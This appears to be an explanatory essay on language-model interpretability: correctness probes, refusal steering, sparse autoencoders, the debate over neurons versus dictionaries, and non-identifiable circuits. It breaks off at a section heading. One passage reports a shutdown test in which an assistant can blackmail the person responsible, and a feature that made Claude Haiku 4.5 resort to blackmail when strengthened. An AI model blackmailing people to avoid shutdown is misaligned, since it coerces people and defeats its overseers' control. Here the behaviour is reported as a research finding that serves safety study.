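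When a probe predicts whether a model will answer correctly before the model has written anything, the main alternative explanation is that the question's text alone would allow the same prediction. For instance, a question that mentions a recent year may concern events after the model's training, so a classifier could predict a wrong answer from the year alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes on the activation at the end of the prompt with four classifiers that used only features of the question. On 784 questions, Qwen3-1.7B's activations improved the prediction of a correct answer by 2.4 percentage points over the best of these classifiers, a gain within the variation between test runs.

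On two public collections of trivia questions, Llama 3.2 3B's activations added 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen. Most of this lead remained after Kazei removed the questions Llama had refused to answer. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because a larger Qwen model gained only 5.8 points on the first collection. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage of Llama's training that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. This explanation is plausible but untested. The activations were compared with the question's text, so the result doesn't show that they beat Llama's own output.

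Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used a probe to read activations from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning on logic puzzles, including only responses that had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. But on a second set of puzzles, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the activations. The probe still detected more than question difficulty, because given a correct and an incorrect response to the same question, it scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. However, a second language model that Kirin trained to predict correctness from only the text of the 48 tokens was about as accurate as the probe, so the text already contained much of the information.

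Training can also narrow the gap between what can be learned from a model's activations and what can be learned from its output. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics. A probe of the activations distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the best confidence measure based on the output. After training that rewarded both correct answers and accurate confidence, the figures were 0.929 and 0.865, which reduced the gap by more than half.

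### Recalling something false

Some of what looks like knowledge of the truth may only be a sign that the model is recalling an association. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they count as correct, but it can also lead the model to wrongly give the same answer for "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For an obscure person, the model may have no such association and guess a city.

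Cheang and colleagues separated these two kinds of error by stopping the last token from attending to the subject's name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Probes on the last token's activation distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC was only 0.69 for associated errors. The probability of the answer token did worse, with an AUROC of 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49, no better than guessing, for associated ones. Some of the difference between the two kinds of error is unsurprising, because the researchers identified associated errors by a property that correct answers tend to have. But associated errors also resembled correct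 answers in how strongly the network represented the subject, which the researchers had not used to sort them.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether its output is true. The states still carry some information about truth, since 0.69 is better than chance. But the errors they miss may be the more troublesome ones in practice. Associated errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and only 1% about the least popular, so a detector built on these signals would tend to miss errors about well-known people and places.

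### Correctness depends on the world

Suppose a model correctly names the holder of a marathon record, and someone breaks the record the next day. The same prompt still produces the same activations and, if the model always picks its most probable token, the same answer, which is now wrong. No probe could detect from the activations that the answer had become wrong.

An output is correct if it matches the world, and Kazei points out that the model need not represent whether it does. A correctness probe therefore has to use internal signals that usually accompany correct answers, such as familiarity with the subject, an easy question or agreement with the training text. These signals can be very useful, but they fail when the training text is wrong or out of date, or when a strong association points to the wrong answer.

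Probes trained to predict correctness on one task can fail on others, which suggests that they don't learn one general signal of correctness. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained correctness probes on seven datasets and tested each probe on all of them. Probes transferred well between collections of general factual questions, but not to mathematics or biology. Training on all the other tasks together didn't fix this, nor did searching for the best combination of the other tasks' directions.

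Most pairs of directions had a cosine below 0.5, but the pair from two trivia collections had one above 0.7. "Orthogonal" in the title is a little strong, because two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a pair just below 0.5 would be far from orthogonal. Still, probes with more similar directions transferred better (a correlation of 0.59), and the activations differed more between tasks than between right and wrong answers.

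Armstrong and colleagues found that the directions from their three knowledge benchmarks were similar to one another but nearly orthogonal to the one from TruthfulQA. In Kazei's experiments, Llama's correctness probe kept 81% of its advantage when moved between datasets, but all three datasets consisted of short factual questions. Qwen's and Gemma's probes lost their advantage even between these datasets. A correctness probe therefore needs to be tested on each new kind of task, using answers that somebody has checked.

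### The model's own decisions

Unlike the correctness of an answer, a refusal is something the network itself produces. If the model always picks its most probable token, the final activation before the first word determines whether that word begins a refusal, so that activation must contain the information. In Kazei's experiments, probes on Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B distinguished upcoming refusals from wrong answers 7.4 and 16.3 percentage points better, respectively, than predictions from the question's text.

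Kazei also steered Qwen along the direction found by the refusal probe. Adding a vector slightly shorter than the activation made 97% of the wrong responses start with typical refusal words, but only 30% became real refusals. Steering in the opposite direction changed up to 77% of refusals into wrong answers. It did not uncover correct answers hidden behind the refusals, which suggests that the direction controls how the model begins its response rather than whether it has the fact.

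A forecast is also a decision by the model, whether or not it proves correct. Sarfati and colleagues studied an 8-billion-parameter model that reads news articles, writes out its reasoning, and gives an answer with a stated probability. They removed one article at a time and ran the model again. In 460 of 1,303 cases, the stated probability moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of those cases, the written reasoning changed no more than it normally did between runs with identical prompts, so the text gave no clear sign of the article's influence.

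A probe trained to predict whether forecasts would prove correct did register the influence. In 78.5% of the 107 cases, its reading moved in the same direction as the forecast. Across these removals and 489 cases in which the researchers inserted a misleading article, the size of the probe's shift correlated at 0.565 with the size of the forecast's shift. For changes in the reasoning text, measured only on the removals, the correlation was 0.215.

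The researchers used another probe, which had a different design and read a different layer, to estimate how likely a forecast was to come true. It was no better than the model's stated confidence at separating forecasts that came true from those that did not (an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758), but its probabilities were more accurate. When the model stated a confidence of about 93%, it was right only 70% of the time, and the probe largely avoided such overconfidence. The activations therefore helped to correct the model's stated confidence and to follow changes in the forecast.

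Although the reasoning omitted the article's influence, the output still showed it, because the stated probability changed. Anyone able to run the model with and without an article could have compared the two forecasts. The measure of how much the reasoning changed was also crude. It counted overlapping words and characters, so it could miss a small edit that mattered. Sarfati and colleagues call the probe that tracked changes in the forecast a "lie detector", but leaving an influence out of an explanation isn't necessarily lying, and the probe's reading doesn't identify which article changed the forecast.

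## Is there one right way to divide an activation into meaningful parts?

Researchers used every probe described so far to look for something they had named in advance, such as a part of speech or a wrong answer. To learn what an activation represents without naming candidates first, they have to divide it into parts and work out what each part represents. The obvious parts are the individual numbers, and inside an MLP each number is the output of one neuron.

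### When single numbers matter

Whether single numbers are sensible units depends on what the network does with them next. Suppose a layer produces the activation $h = (2, 1)$ and the next layer multiplies it by the weights $W = (3, -1)$. The result is $3 \cdot 2 - 1 \cdot 1 = 5$. Now we rotate every activation by about 53 degrees and change the next layer's weights to compensate:

$$h' = Rh, \qquad W' = WR^{-1}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

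The activation becomes $(0.4, 2.2)$ and the weights become $(2.6, 1.8)$. Both numbers in the activation have changed, but the result is still $2.6 \cdot 0.4 + 1.8 \cdot 2.2 = 5$. The result stays the same for every input, because $W'h' = WR^{-1}Rh = Wh$. If the first number used to track whether a text is in French, both numbers now partly track it.

Apart from the rescaling step, we can rotate the residual stream in this way without changing what the network computes, but we can't do the same with the neurons of an MLP, because the MLP applies a function to each number separately. For example, a function that turns negative numbers into zero changes $(2, -1)$ into $(2, 0)$. If we first rotate $(2, -1)$ to $(2, 1)$, the function leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives $(2, -1)$ instead of $(2, 0)$. So the individual neurons of an MLP matter to its computation in a way that the individual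 numbers of the residual stream do not, though this doesn't mean that each neuron has one job that a person could understand.

### Neurons with several triggers

The best-known counterexample is neuron 4e:55 of the image network InceptionV1, which responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Cammarata recounts that a 2023 Anthropic study of a small language model scored neurons on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project he started at OpenAI that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

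The leading explanation was *superposition*, which Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in toy models. According to this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this could work. Let the features be French text, DNA sequences and chess notation, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

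The activation is the sum of the directions of the text's features. To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the activation and that feature's direction, then sets negative results to zero.

| Features in the text | Activation | Products with $d_1, d_2, d_3$ | Final readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| DNA | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
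| French and DNA | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network reads any feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When two occur together, it reads each at half strength, and when all three do, it misses them all. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of texts, about 2.9% of texts contain exactly one of them and only 0.03% contain more, so errors are rare and the network represents a third feature with little loss of accuracy. If each occurred in half of all texts, half the texts would cause errors. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only for features that seldom occur together.

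The second neuron in this example is positive for DNA and negative for chess. Someone who studied only this neuron would find that it responds to two unrelated topics, even though each feature has a definite direction. If real networks work like this, researchers should look for directions rather than individual neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to find such directions without anyone naming them. Researchers record activations from one layer of the original network on a large collection of text. For each activation $h$, the SAE computes a long list of strengths $f$, one for every entry in its dictionary, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

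$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d.$$

ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero, and each column of $W_d$ is one dictionary entry, a direction in the space of activations. Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises using many entries, or using them strongly, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The entries have a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the entries very long and the strengths very small. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the few largest strengths. Afterwards, a person or a language model labels an entry by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. Dictionaries for commercial models have reached 34 million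 entries.

In the example above, a dictionary with entries $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ could rebuild the activation $(1, 0)$ exactly as either $d_1$ or $2d_1 + d_2 + d_3$. The penalties are $\lambda$ and $4\lambda$, so training favours $d_1$, which is the right answer. For French text about DNA, the right answer $d_1 + d_2$ has a penalty of $2\lambda$, but an extra entry pointing in the direction $(0.5, 0.87)$ would rebuild the same activation with a penalty of only $\lambda$. If such texts are common enough, an SAE with room for more entries can lower its loss by adding this combined entry, whether or not the original network ever uses the combination as a unit.

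The rebuilt activations also leave something out. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when a language model has to continue from the SAE's version of a single layer, it usually predicts text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers made the damage look smaller by reporting the rise in loss on a linear scale, although a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Others in the discussion mostly accepted the criticism, but thought that an imperfect copy could still be useful and that a dictionary's quality also depends on how well people can explain its entries.

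### Testing the dictionaries

If an activation had one natural set of parts, we would expect SAEs of different sizes to agree on them. Leask and colleagues (2025) found that larger dictionaries often contain combinations of entries from smaller ones. They also trained a second SAE on the dictionary entries of the first, and it split an entry for Einstein, for example, into entries for scientists, Germany and famous people. All of these divisions may be accurate, just as it is accurate to describe Einstein as a German-born scientist, but which entries count as basic depends on the size of the dictionary.

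An SAE's entries depend on its random starting values as well as on the arbitrary choice of size. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations and changed only those starting values. For dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on one of Llama 3 8B's MLPs, only 30% of the entries appeared in both runs. SAEs trained with the penalty in the formula above overlapped more between runs than SAEs that keep only the largest strengths. The unshared entries may still describe something real, since a large dictionary may contain only a sample of an even larger set of reasonable descriptions. But a single run doesn't provide an inventory of what the network represents.

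More worryingly, SAEs trained on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, had entries that automatic scoring rated about as interpretable as those from trained networks. One possible reason is that text itself consists of many features that seldom occur together, and random layers largely preserve that structure. They might also create or amplify it. An entry can therefore have a clear label and a convincing set of example texts without the network having learned anything. Some entries from trained networks clearly reflect learned computation, but the usual averages over a whole dictionary don't separate them from the rest. This is much the same problem as with the probes that Hewitt and Liang tested on random tags, and it also needs a control.

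SAEs could still be worth using if they helped with practical tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in 2025 by comparing detectors of harmful requests that used SAE entries with ordinary linear probes on the raw activations. The probes did better, particularly on requests unlike those used in training. This was disappointing because a detector built from the network's own concepts should handle unfamiliar cases better than one fitted to whatever numbers happened to separate the training examples. The work contributed to a change in the team's research strategy.

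### Features of the activations and features of the model

All these SAEs learn only from recorded activations. Some researchers think this is the underlying problem, and that any method that examines one layer's activations in isolation will tend to find *features of the activations*, meaning patterns that describe the recorded numbers compactly. We want *features of the model*, meaning the quantities that its later layers compute with.

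A dictionary's entries can differ in several ways from the parts the network uses. The dictionary may pick up structure that comes from the data. If a network receives people's heights and weights and uses them separately, its activations will still show that tall people tend to be heavier, and the dictionary may well acquire an entry for "tall and heavy". The dictionary may also divide activations more finely than the network does. For example, if a layer represents the date as a position on a circle, an SAE might cover the circle with 52 short arcs, while later layers distinguish only the four seasons.

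An SAE may also learn combinations of features that the network uses separately. For example, an activation might represent the gender and number of a French noun, which later layers read separately. An SAE with four entries could learn "masculine", "feminine", "singular" and "plural", with two entries active for each noun. Or it could learn an entry for each combination, such as "masculine singular", with only one active. Training favours the second dictionary because it is sparser, even though the network uses the first.

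The last problem concerns the intermediate steps of a calculation. Say an MLP has to square a whole number $x$ from 0 to 3, and does it with three neurons:

$$x^2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2).$$

For $x = 3$ the neurons have the values 3, 2 and 1, and the output is $3 + 4 + 2 = 9$. The rest of the network receives only this weighted sum, so only the direction $(1, 2, 2)$ matters to it. That direction can't be identified from the recorded values alone. An SAE would more likely divide the activations into ranges of $x$, and its entries might still look sensible.

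When researchers debated this argument in early 2025, several thought it proved less than its supporters suggested. One objection was that we can test a feature by removing it and seeing whether the output changes as expected. This test rules out features the network ignores, but we often don't know exactly what change to expect, and a direction that only resembles the one the network uses would probably pass too.

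Another reply was that a translation needn't divide an activation the way the network does. Someone who can find "masculine singular" and "masculine plural" can add up their effects on later layers to get the effect of "masculine", and for many purposes it is enough to know which concepts are present. This seems right for monitoring, but it is less satisfactory for tracing a computation, because one simple connection in the network then appears as many connections between the wrong units.

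Sparsity also doesn't always favour combinations. If three features from one group and three from another are active at the same time, a dictionary of combinations needs nine active entries, while a dictionary of separate features needs only six. Supporters of the argument accepted this, and agreed that they hadn't shown the whole approach to be hopeless. They argued that the sparsest description may not be the one the network uses, so we have to examine the rest of the network to find out which one it uses.

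In the squaring example this is easy, because we can measure how much the output changes when each neuron's value changes slightly, and the result is $(1, 2, 2)$ for every input. For larger models, researchers have tried dictionaries that cover several layers at once, dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input, and methods that break up the weights. With the first two, researchers can still mistake structure in the data for structure in the model if the data pass through several layers unchanged. Working from the weights avoids some of this confusion, but the same weights could be harmless on one kind of input and dangerous on another, so someone still has to look at what the inputs mean.

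Methods designed to account for most of an activation can also miss a feature because it is small. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) describe how a network trained to compute several features equally well represents the simple ones more strongly than the complex ones. Suppose a simple feature shifts an activation by 10 and a complex one shifts it by 1. Leaving out the simple feature adds 100 to an SAE's squared error, while leaving out the complex one adds 1, even if both matter equally to the output. The complex features may well be the ones we most want to find, since a simple property is often easy to read from the text.

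### Looking at what a feature feeds

Anthropic's researchers have tested whether a feature's connections to later layers reveal its role better than the texts that activate it. The first example in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which the company describes as preliminary, is a prompt that asks for the colour of grass. The prompt activated two features from a dictionary covering several layers. Both responded to the word "green" and to code about the colour, and both directly raised the probability of words for green. Suppressing one of them changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

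The inactive-looking feature connected mainly to later features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, such as the "6dbe5b" in a web page's source, while the other connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". This suggested that the first feature should matter when a prompt asks for a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed that feature, the answer changed from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

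They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature had an effect on a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to have that effect. In the table, 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| What Opus saw for each feature | Average rank of the right one |
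|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts and the later features it feeds | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than guessing with the usual descriptions. Downstream connections helped slightly, but there were only ten groups. The result means that two features with nearly the same label can do quite different things. Because the groups were deliberately made up of confusing cases, it doesn't mean that most labels are useless.

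This can matter for safety testing. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and can blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses. Anthropic found several features related to desperation, but only one had connections suggesting acting out of desperation rather than talking about it. It was also the only one that made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened.

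### The case for going back to neurons

Neurons have an advantage over every dictionary because the network itself computes with them, so using them requires no second network and loses nothing in reconstruction. Several studies from 2026 dispute both of their supposed weaknesses, that they are not sparse and not readable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as SAE entries do, and used the neurons directly to trace how the model reaches an output.

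Cammarata, who had helped to make the cat-and-car neuron famous, went further in October 2026. He now thinks that the original evidence for superposition was a misreading, and that neuron 4e:55 responds to a V shape that the two kinds of picture share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in MIT Technology Review. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) reports that the neuron also responds to pointed fox faces and V-shaped jets of water, and that round objects suppress it. Without this further evidence, his explanation would be unconvincing, because one can always invent a label broad enough to cover two triggers.

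The other classic example was a circuit in which a signal for cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. 高 reports that these neurons turned out to detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. They had looked like dog detectors because the training pictures contained so many dogs, and the method for drawing a neuron's ideal picture tended to draw a dog. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads the combination in which the car was supposedly hidden, and that he knows of no second published circuit like it.

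He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural features that help deep layers learn. In the last layer, where he had previously found almost no neurons that were easy to interpret, 99–100% now were. Neurons stayed easy to interpret in versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A smaller network had one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had many for particular cars.

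高 describes a more extreme test, in which Cammarata reduced one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Each of the ten neurons was broad but understandable, whereas superposition would seem to predict neurons that respond to a mix of unrelated things. One neuron, for example, detected curves and rings and did the work of about ten earlier curve detectors. This is good evidence that a network short of neurons doesn't always pack unrelated things together, but it is weaker evidence against superposition itself. The calculation with three features showed that superposition is useful when features are rare, and this early layer deals with curves and circles, which occur in nearly every picture.

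Language models are the harder case because they must handle a vast number of rare things. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of each neuron, counted separately) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls these audits preliminary and warns that the figures depend on how strong an activation must be to count, and on what counts as one job.

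In Cammarata's view, much of what looks like a jumble in a neuron's responses is the result of "recursive generalization", in which the neuron's role expands during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains how the neuron's responses are related. But a long enough chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so the explanation is persuasive only where someone has tracked the neuron during training.

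*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion, relies less on such judgements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many small MLPs called experts. Switching off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations at each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that far outweighed the others.

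Tigges and colleagues had AI agents describe each neuron, then checked whether others could use the descriptions. A model that saw only the description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and new text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The 95% is for telling relevant passages from random ones, which is easy for a neuron about, say, Colorado. In a stricter test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with values guessed from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, and their descriptions work best for the strongest activations.

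Some of the confusion about neurons may come from studying only what triggers them, as with the two "green" features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

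Experiments with human viewers have found dictionary features to be a better basis than neurons for interpreting image networks. But Cammarata reportedly found that SAE entries respond to a range of inputs several times broader than neurons do, which is the opposite of what the people who built SAEs intended. These results may depend on the network and the tools.

### From readable neurons to explained behaviour

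Suppose that nearly every neuron does have a short, accurate description. The next difficulty is how many of them we need. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, and measured how many neurons each had to keep to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Within each family of ordinary models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total grew 36-fold, so the number needed went up:

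| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also looks less sparse if we count the expert that every token passes through, which they left untouched. Their rule then keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons seemed selective largely because each model had sorted the tokens before sending them to the experts.

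Arora and colleagues' circuits are evidence that explaining a particular answer often doesn't require every neuron that the model needs to predict text well. But we can understand every part of a machine without understanding what the machine does. Each transistor in the 6502 chip is a switch that we understand, yet Jonas and Kording's methods didn't find the adder. Facts in a language model seem to be spread across many neurons, much as the adder is spread across many transistors. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

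Critics of Cammarata's essay and its more enthusiastic readers disagree roughly on this question. *Media Monitor* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood, and Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Potts's description fits the essay better than it fits the measurements in the companion paper. Cammarata himself says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

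Labels may also depend on the texts researchers use to obtain them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that a main reason for studying these models was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron's description can be right for 10 billion tokens of ordinary text and still omit what the neuron does in the rare case we are worried about.

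In practice, neurons and dictionaries have so far had similar results. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAE entries had done worse than probes at Google DeepMind. They steered a model about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into it. Unlike the classifiers, they needed no labelled examples, which is an advantage when nobody yet knows what to look for.

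## Can different explanations fit the same network equally well?

Even a good description of every neuron doesn't explain how a network reaches its answers. To explain that, researchers need to identify which parts of the network take part in a whole computation and what algorithm they carry out. With the activations, the weights and unlimited interventions, they can test such an explanation very thoroughly, but a rival explanation may pass all the same tests.

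An explanation is *identifiable* if the available evidence rules out all the alternatives. When it isn't, collecting more evidence of the same kind won't help, so researchers need either a new kind of test or an extra assumption.

### Two circuits in four neurons

Suppose a network receives two bits, $a$ and $b$, and has to answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. It has four neurons:

$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \quad n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \quad n_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \quad n_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a).$$

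It answers "yes" if the score $n_1 - 2n_2 + n_3 + n_4$ is above 0.5.

| $a$ | $b$ | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | $n_4$ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

A *circuit* is a set of parts that reproduces a behaviour by itself. We can find every circuit here by keeping each subset of the neurons in turn, setting the rest to zero and checking all four inputs. Of the 16 subsets, six always give the right answer. Two are minimal, meaning that removing any neuron breaks them. One is $n_1$ and $n_2$, which count the ones and cancel the count if it reaches two. The other is $n_3$ and $n_4$, which detect $a$ without $b$ and $b$ without $a$. The two circuits use different algorithms and share no neurons, but they are equally accurate and the same size,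 so we can't choose between them by accuracy or size.

In the full network, ablating $n_1$, $n_3$ or $n_4$ alone changes no answers, but ablating $n_2$ alone makes the network answer "yes" to two ones. A researcher might conclude that $n_2$ is the only neuron that matters, although one of the minimal circuits doesn't contain it.

A single circuit can also have several interpretations. In a normal run, $n_3$ and $n_4$ are never active together, so the last step of their circuit could be "at least one of them" or "exactly one of them". If we run the circuit by itself and switch on both neurons, it outputs "yes", which fits only "at least one". But no input ever produces that state, so this intervention distinguishes two descriptions that both fit everything the circuit normally does.

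In this case the full explanation is that the network has two routes and normally uses both, which we know because we could check every subset. Researchers who study a large model usually find one circuit that works, and may not learn how many others would also have worked.

### From toy networks to language models

Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively for explanations of small multilayer perceptrons trained on Boolean functions. They tried finding circuits first and then interpreting them as algorithms, and also tried starting with candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that could implement them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the outcome as overwhelming non-identifiability. Networks had several circuits that made no errors, single circuits had several interpretations, and several algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network. The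 number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

These were toy networks, but the evidence so far suggests that the problem persists in models trained on real text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports structurally different circuits with the same function in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gave questions in ordinary English to language models from three families and tested every subset of the small groups of neurons that a typical study would report. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that the amount of ambiguity depends on the case and that researchers can measure it.

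Having several circuits matters mainly if they are not interchangeable. If they all carry out the same computation, choosing between them is mostly a choice of how to represent it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* interprets its results this way. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied choices that a careful analyst could defend either way and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Two competent teams could therefore disagree about what the same network will do after an intervention, without either having made a mistake.

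### Matching a network to an algorithm

The second strategy starts from an algorithm, so it needs a definition of what it means for a network to carry it out. The usual choice is *causal abstraction*, which requires a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's variables that remains correct when we intervene on the network.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. Two circles match two squares, and a circle with a square matches a star with a triangle because the objects within each pair differ. One possible algorithm uses two intermediate variables, where $B_1$ records whether the first two objects are the same and $B_2$ records whether the last two are. It answers "yes" if $B_1 =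 B_2$.

Now take a network with inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$, each 0 or 1. Its first layer has four neurons, which compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, and the same two differences for $x_3$ and $x_4$. The first two neurons add up to $d_1$, which is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and the other two add up to $d_2$. Later layers compute

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,(d_1 + d_2)\big),$$

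and we read $y = 0$ as "yes" and any positive value as "no". The proposed mapping assigns the first two neurons to $B_1$ and the other two to $B_2$.

We can test it with the input (1, 1, 1, 0). The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so $y = 0.01$, which means "no". We then patch the two neurons assigned to $B_2$ with their values from an input whose second pair does match. The algorithm predicts that the answer changes to "yes", and the network's output does fall to 0. In general, the mapping $\tau$ has to satisfy

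$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every permitted intervention $i$. Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, and $\omega$ translates an intervention on one into an intervention on the other. Intervening on the network and then translating has to give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

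The neurons of a trained network rarely divide so neatly. In an earlier study, Geiger, Icard and colleagues looked for such a grouping of neurons in a network trained on this task. They found none, but they found the algorithm after rotating a layer's activations. The definition therefore usually lets us transform the activations before grouping them, and which explanations fit the network depends on which transformations we allow.

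Geiger and colleagues give an example of how much a translation can add. Suppose a system computes $D_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $D_2$, the final answer, directly from all four inputs. It has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but we can define one that always has the right value: 1 if $D_1 = D_2$, otherwise 0. Under that translation, the system implements the original algorithm, including $B_2$, the variable for the second pair. However, setting $B_1$ by hand in this system requires changing the function that computes $D_2$ as well as overwriting a value. It is debatable whether the system checks the second pair or whether our translation supplied that step.

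### When every algorithm fits

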